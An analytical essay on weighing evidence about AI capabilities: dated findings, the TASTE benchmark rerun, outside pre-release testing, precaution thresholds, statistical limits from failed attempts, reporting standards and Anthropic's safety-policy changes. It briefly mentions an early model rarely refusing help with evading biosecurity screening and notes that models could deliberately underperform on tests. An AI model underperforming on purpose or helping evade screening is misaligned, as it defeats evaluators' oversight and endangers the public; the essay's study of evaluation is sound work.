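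None of this shows that Walters and Wilder were wrong to report that ChatGPT invented 55% of its references in their test. That claim could still be false, but only the broader claim that language models invent references can go out of date. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that a dated result remains evidence about the system tested and that no fixed reduction in weight for age would be right. The reported score on a benchmark of software repairs rose from 33.2% for GPT-4o to 74.9% for GPT-5, although the tools around the models had changed too. The newer model might score almost the same as the older one on an exam that the older one had nearly mastered. Findings about how people and institutions work may stay current for longer.

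Some of the 50 findings may have been exaggerated from the start, since striking results attract citations. If an effect is strong in the oldest of the 20 models and fades in later ones, the models have probably changed. If the oldest model doesn't show the effect, the original finding may have been false, or true only of earlier models such as the one Walters and Wilder used. Only a rerun on the original model would show which.

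Most of the expired findings reported model failures, so their expiry means that models can now do more. This makes the 44% very different from SCORE's failure rate. A social-science claim that fails to replicate probably described an effect that was smaller than reported or absent, whereas a claim that models can't count letters probably fails on a new model because that model can count them. A date and model name therefore matter most for claims that AI cannot do something. Turner's (2026) commentary, also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives a recent example. A paper from April 2026 reported that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain exam questions, but it tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

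### A benchmark rerun after three months

Newer models do not always score higher. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident in their ratings, and estimated that another human expert would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

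Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two newer models scored near chance (50%), and one scored below it.

A model guessing at random on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Fable 5's result was at the edge of that range, and it was also the highest of several scores. The fall from 60% to 50% is a difference of nine pairs. The newer models may be worse at this task, the August score may have been partly luck, or the two tests may have differed in some detail of the setup. Running Fable 5 and its successors side by side, many times and on new pairs, would help show which explanation is right. For now, the rerun removes much of the reason to think that models had begun to acquire this skill.

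*TASTE* measures only how often a model agrees with experts about written proposals, so the low scores do not show that newer models lack research judgement in general. Another benchmark, *TasteVal* (2026), compares AI systems with human experts on their taste in experimental research. A result on one benchmark would therefore neither replicate nor refute a result on the other.

### Outside testers

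Most people cannot run a model before its release, so early checks on a company's claims depend on whom the company gives access to. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such check unusually clearly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

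OpenAI's products include separate programs that block dangerous biology requests. SecureBio also tested an early version of the model with these programs switched off and found that it rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with all safeguards on had refused these requests throughout, so the finding concerned a second layer of protection, the model's own refusals. OpenAI made the change after learning which test the model had failed, so only a new set of requests would show whether the improvement extends beyond that test.

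The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model and two others on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers had not deliberately planted any way to break in, so the testers could not have steered the models towards a known answer. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the test. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do but not what a member of the public could get them to do.

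Visiting testers usually can't see how many runs the company made or which results it decided not to publish. In autumn 2026, two companies announced arrangements that could give outside testers this information. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, while Transluce and Goodfire develop methods for examining how models work.

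| Evaluators | What they may see | What they may publish | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what employees see | Reports that Anthropic cannot veto | Require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than the METR staff | Less than the METR staff | Set tighter limits on publication |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | What falls within each group's agreed scope | Their own independent reports | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

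Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed. An evaluator that hopes to keep its access has some reason to be lenient. METR also works with both companies, so a mistake in its methods could affect its reports on both.

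The agreed scope matters most when an OpenAI assessor reports no problem. If a group's agreement covers only deception, its silence about hacking is not evidence that the model is bad at hacking. Delays could also matter, because a report held back for three months might describe a model that most customers no longer use. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5 after 84 days.

The effect of a redaction depends on what it removes. Suppose an assessor finds that a company ran a dangerous-capability test 40 times with different settings and published the three lowest scores. The company could reasonably black out the test questions, and readers would still learn how it had chosen the results. If it blacked out the number 40, readers would see three low scores and no sign that they had been selected. Assessors could limit this risk by agreeing in advance that the number of runs, the range of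 scores and the reason for each redaction will stay in the public report.

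## How much evidence to demand when a capability is dangerous

Outside checks can take months, and a developer usually has to choose a model's safeguards sooner. It can take a precaution without being convinced that the model is dangerous, just as homeowners insure houses they don't expect to burn down. A precaution is worthwhile when:

probability of the danger × loss the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

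Suppose a misused model could cause a loss of 100 units, and a precaution costing 2 units would prevent all of it. If the developer puts the probability of that loss at 1%, the precaution prevents an average loss of 1 unit, which is less than it costs. If a showcase raises the developer's estimate to 5%, the average loss prevented rises to 5 units. The developer should then take the precaution, even though the claim that the model is dangerous is still probably false.

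Fairly weak evidence can make this difference. Moving from 1% to the break-even point of 2% takes a likelihood ratio of about 2. In the earlier example of a system that might succeed by luck, one success picked from 20 tries had a ratio of 3, which would raise 1% to about 3%. A success picked from 100 tries had a ratio of 1.15, which would raise it to only about 1.15%, still below the break-even point.

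The probability must cover every step that leads to the harm, not just the capability. If there is a 5% chance that a model could help make a weapon, and a 10% chance that anyone would then use it to cause the loss, the probability of the loss is 0.5%. That is below the 2% break-even point, so the precaution is not worthwhile. If the precaution would prevent only half the loss, the break-even point doubles to 4%.

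In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Holden Karnofsky, who led a later rewrite of the company's safety policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky was also unsure whether the safeguards had been worth the effort they took.

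### The case against acting on weak evidence

If developers act whenever the probability of a danger reaches 5%, about 19 of every 20 alarms will be false. Twenty precautions would use up 40 units and prevent one loss of 100, an average gain of 3 units per alarm. The policy is therefore still worthwhile, but only while people keep responding. If an equally serious danger is certain to arise later, an alarm that makes people about 3 percentage points less likely to act on it cancels that gain. Karnofsky also worries about this. He expects a long "grey zone" in which companies can show neither that risks are low nor that they are high, and a company that stopped work during that period might seem to be crying wolf.

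Companies can also benefit from frightening claims, because customers may want a model with the hacking ability that makes it dangerous. In the dispute over Mythos, both Anthropic and AISLE had products to sell. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledges that the company's warnings have brought accusations of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. Readers can allow for this motive. Suppose a company would publish an alarming demonstration 80% of the time if the danger were real, and 40% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises a 1% probability of danger to just under 2%, so the precaution narrowly fails the test.

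Restrictions may also protect the largest companies, which can most easily afford testing teams and lawyers. The French developer Mistral objected to a safety report that it said penalised open models. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral said it was risky to let a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. Mistral has its own interest in the matter because it releases open models, but lost competition is a real harm. If it raised the cost of the precaution from 2 units to 6, a 5% probability would no longer be enough to justify the precaution.

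These objections are much stronger against burdensome, permanent measures than against light, reversible ones. A permanent ban that imposes a burden of 30 units is justified only if the probability is above 30%. A filter that the developer can loosen next month is justified at a far lower probability, and it gives testers time to find out whether the alarm was warranted. When a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, a short delay is the reversible choice, because the developer can still publish them later but can never recall them once they are out.

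### What failed attempts can show

A developer that leaves out a precaution often relies on an absence claim, such as that the model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. Usually the evidence is a series of failures. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that it fails 60 times in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible at 95% confidence:

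*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate after *n* independent failures and no successes is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Sixty failures are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to about 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

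A 5% limit on the success rate can be far too high for a dangerous task. If the true rate were 1%, a model would still fail 60 times in a row more than half the time. But if 100 people each made one independent attempt at that rate, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would succeed.

The tries must also be independent. Suppose testers give a model 12 tasks and run each one five times. If the model does the same thing on every run of a task, the 60 failures count as only 12, and the upper limit on its success rate is about 22%.

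The limit applies only to the elicitation methods the testers used. Anthropic (2026) admitted in 2024 that some of its dangerous-capability tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. But if a model succeeds in 5% of single tries, someone who can make ten tries and recognise a success will get one 40% of the time. More failures with the same weak prompt would not reveal this, nor would they help if the model were deliberately underperforming.

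One valid success refutes the claim that a model cannot do something, however many times the model has failed. If it fails 999 times and succeeds once, the failures are good evidence that it rarely succeeds, but it can succeed. This is true even if a critic reports only the success.

However, the success has to be real. If an automatic marker wrongly accepts one failure in 1,000, a model with no ability will probably appear to succeed at least once in 1,000 runs. Testers should check the successful run for marking errors, leaked answers and human help. Developers who mean that a model seldom succeeds should give a success rate, because a single success would not refute it.

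### Reporting the evidence for safety

Many company reports leave out what readers need to judge a low score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting results on chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard includes a three-page template, and outsiders can use its criteria to grade a company's report.

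| What STREAM asks a report to state | How a low score could mislead without it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and the safeguards active during the test | Filters may have blocked answers that the model could give |
| The elicitation methods and the number of runs | The testers may have tried too little |
| How people scored, or another comparison | A low score may still be better than most experts' |
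| An example question and the marking method | The test may have little to do with the danger |
| Which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the danger | The company could choose the pass mark after seeing the score |

The comparison with people matters because o3 got fewer than half of the virology questions right and still outscored most of the virologists. The marking method can also change without readers noticing. OpenAI converted a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols to written answers so it would be harder and more realistic. This was sensible, but scores from the two versions are not comparable.

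STREAM also asks companies what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. For example, a company might register that a score below 30% rules out a danger, one above 70% confirms it, and anything in between calls for a longer study. Companies should also report notable disagreements about the results, predict how models will perform in the near future, and state how long staff had to interpret the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues point out that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a company could meet every reporting requirement with a bad test.

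Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Declare and Justify* that developers should also have to list the assumptions behind any claim of safety and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model, developers would have to show that they had considered every relevant route to harm, that their elicitation was good enough, and that failure at the test task implies failure at the dangerous one. The last assumption does not hold if the model could cause the harm another way. A model that cannot write an exploit might still get into a company's network by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

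Claims about future models need further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for testers to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if tests reveal unacceptable danger or if developers can't justify their assumptions. They also think nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions for AI systems that act on their own, so their rule could stop some development without direct evidence that a model is dangerous. By the earlier calculation, such a drastic measure is justified only if danger is very likely or the potential loss is enormous. Much of the disagreement is about how large the loss could be, and whether a halt would prevent it or just let other developers take the lead.

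Requiring developers to state their assumptions is far cheaper than halting development, and it would be useful even if regulators never ordered a halt.

Neither proposal solves the problem of slow evidence. One answer is the twice-yearly trials that an Active Site researcher proposed in the reflections METR published. If a trial finds more danger than the quick benchmark tests suggested, the company tightens its safeguards. This approach assumes that a few months at higher risk would be tolerable. It also assumes that the company can still change the safeguards, so it doesn't work for models whose weights are public. The researcher adds that safeguards can take months to build, so companies should have them ready before a trial shows they need them.

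### Thresholds set in advance

Company safety frameworks resemble preregistrations. They name a dangerous capability before any model has it, and describe what the company will do when one does. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, committing to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

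However, a company runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite its own thresholds. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to tests specified in advance and instead required a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It made the change because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, fixed tests may miss new risks or set off alarms too early. That is a fair point about a fast-moving technology, but a general argument leaves the company more discretion than a fixed test does.

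Some changes came around the time the rule would have mattered. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It said that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risks in question. The threshold for automating AI research has changed more often.

| Date | What would cross the threshold for automated AI research |
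|---|---|
| March 2025 | Either fully automating an entry-level researcher's work or, at a higher level, dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that it means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | A doubling that makes overall progress faster, not one that only offsets a slowdown from other causes |

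On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but said ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. It may also have had good reasons for every revision, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient. A company could help by reporting its results under both the old and new wording for a year after each change.

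Even a stable threshold can't settle a close case. In August Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The gap of 0.03 between METR's figure and the threshold is probably smaller than the error in such an estimate.

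On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Acting on a forecast is reasonable, because benchmarks can show that research has sped up only after it has happened. But Zinner notes that the filing did not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders cannot score the forecast later.

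### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause even if other companies did not. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may become less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

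Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had been slow to act. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for more capable models, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers.

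Karnofsky adds that the pledge was distorting the evidence. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, which would badly hurt the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, but did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements.

Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* objected to Anthropic's statement that it "cannot" make certain commitments alone, arguing that "will not" would have been more accurate. The article concluded that voluntary commitments do not work. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed the company had broken its word.

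Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a more favourable view. They thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But the old policy already had an escape clause if competitors did not take equivalent precautions, and they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. They preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow, and welcomed the new public risk reports. They also warned that Anthropic would still largely be assessing its own work.

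Karnofsky's point about pressure is persuasive, but an independent body could also relieve that pressure by deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. The people who would lose money from a pause would then no longer judge the evidence. Removing the automatic pause also makes the company's announcements less informative. Under the old policy, admitting that a model was dangerous would have triggered a costly pause, which would have made the admission easier to believe.

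Anthropic kept some conditional commitments. It says it will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or if every relevant competitor has strong precautions and its own fall short. It can also pause in other cases. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can therefore pause without a binding promise, but a fixed rule would let outsiders know beforehand what would make it stop.

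### Registering a hazardous test

A detailed public plan for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon might help someone make one. The developer can avoid this by splitting the plan into a public part and a sealed part. The public part would give the model version, the general type of danger, the number of tasks and runs, the computing budget, the pass mark and what the developer will do if the model exceeds it. The sealed part would contain the tasks and the marking key, and the developer would publish a hash of it, as with sealed forecasts.

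A hash would not reveal whether the sealed plan contained only trivial questions, so a trusted reviewer should read the plan before the test and confirm that it matches the public description. After the test, the reviewer would state whether the company followed the plan, what it changed, and whether the result crossed the registered threshold. For published results, McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that a company leave out hazardous details, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in its report. Evaluators embedded in a company could also check for unreported runs.

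The reviewer must be free to disagree. Anthropic says its outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on work from AI developers. They may publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But the policy automatically requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and omits information that matters to the overall risk. Anthropic's leaders and governing bodies decide whether a report meets those conditions. One of those bodies, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also request an outside review of any risk report, though that review may be private.

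An earlier review shows that reviewers can disagree with the company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. This was a judgement about the company's argument, not a finding that the risk was high. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one, with an account of the differences, so readers can see how its view changed.

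Confidentiality can still hide the most important evidence. When METR assessed Anthropic's research acceleration in November, redactions prevented it from sharing the company's forecasts for future models, Zinner reports. A registered plan could reduce this problem by listing conclusions the reviewer may always publish, such as "the model crossed the line" or "the company changed the pass mark".

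Even a bare result can be dangerous, because criminals might learn from it which model to use. The plan could let the reviewer delay publication while the company strengthens its safeguards. It should also set a deadline for publication, so that the company cannot keep an unwelcome result secret indefinitely.
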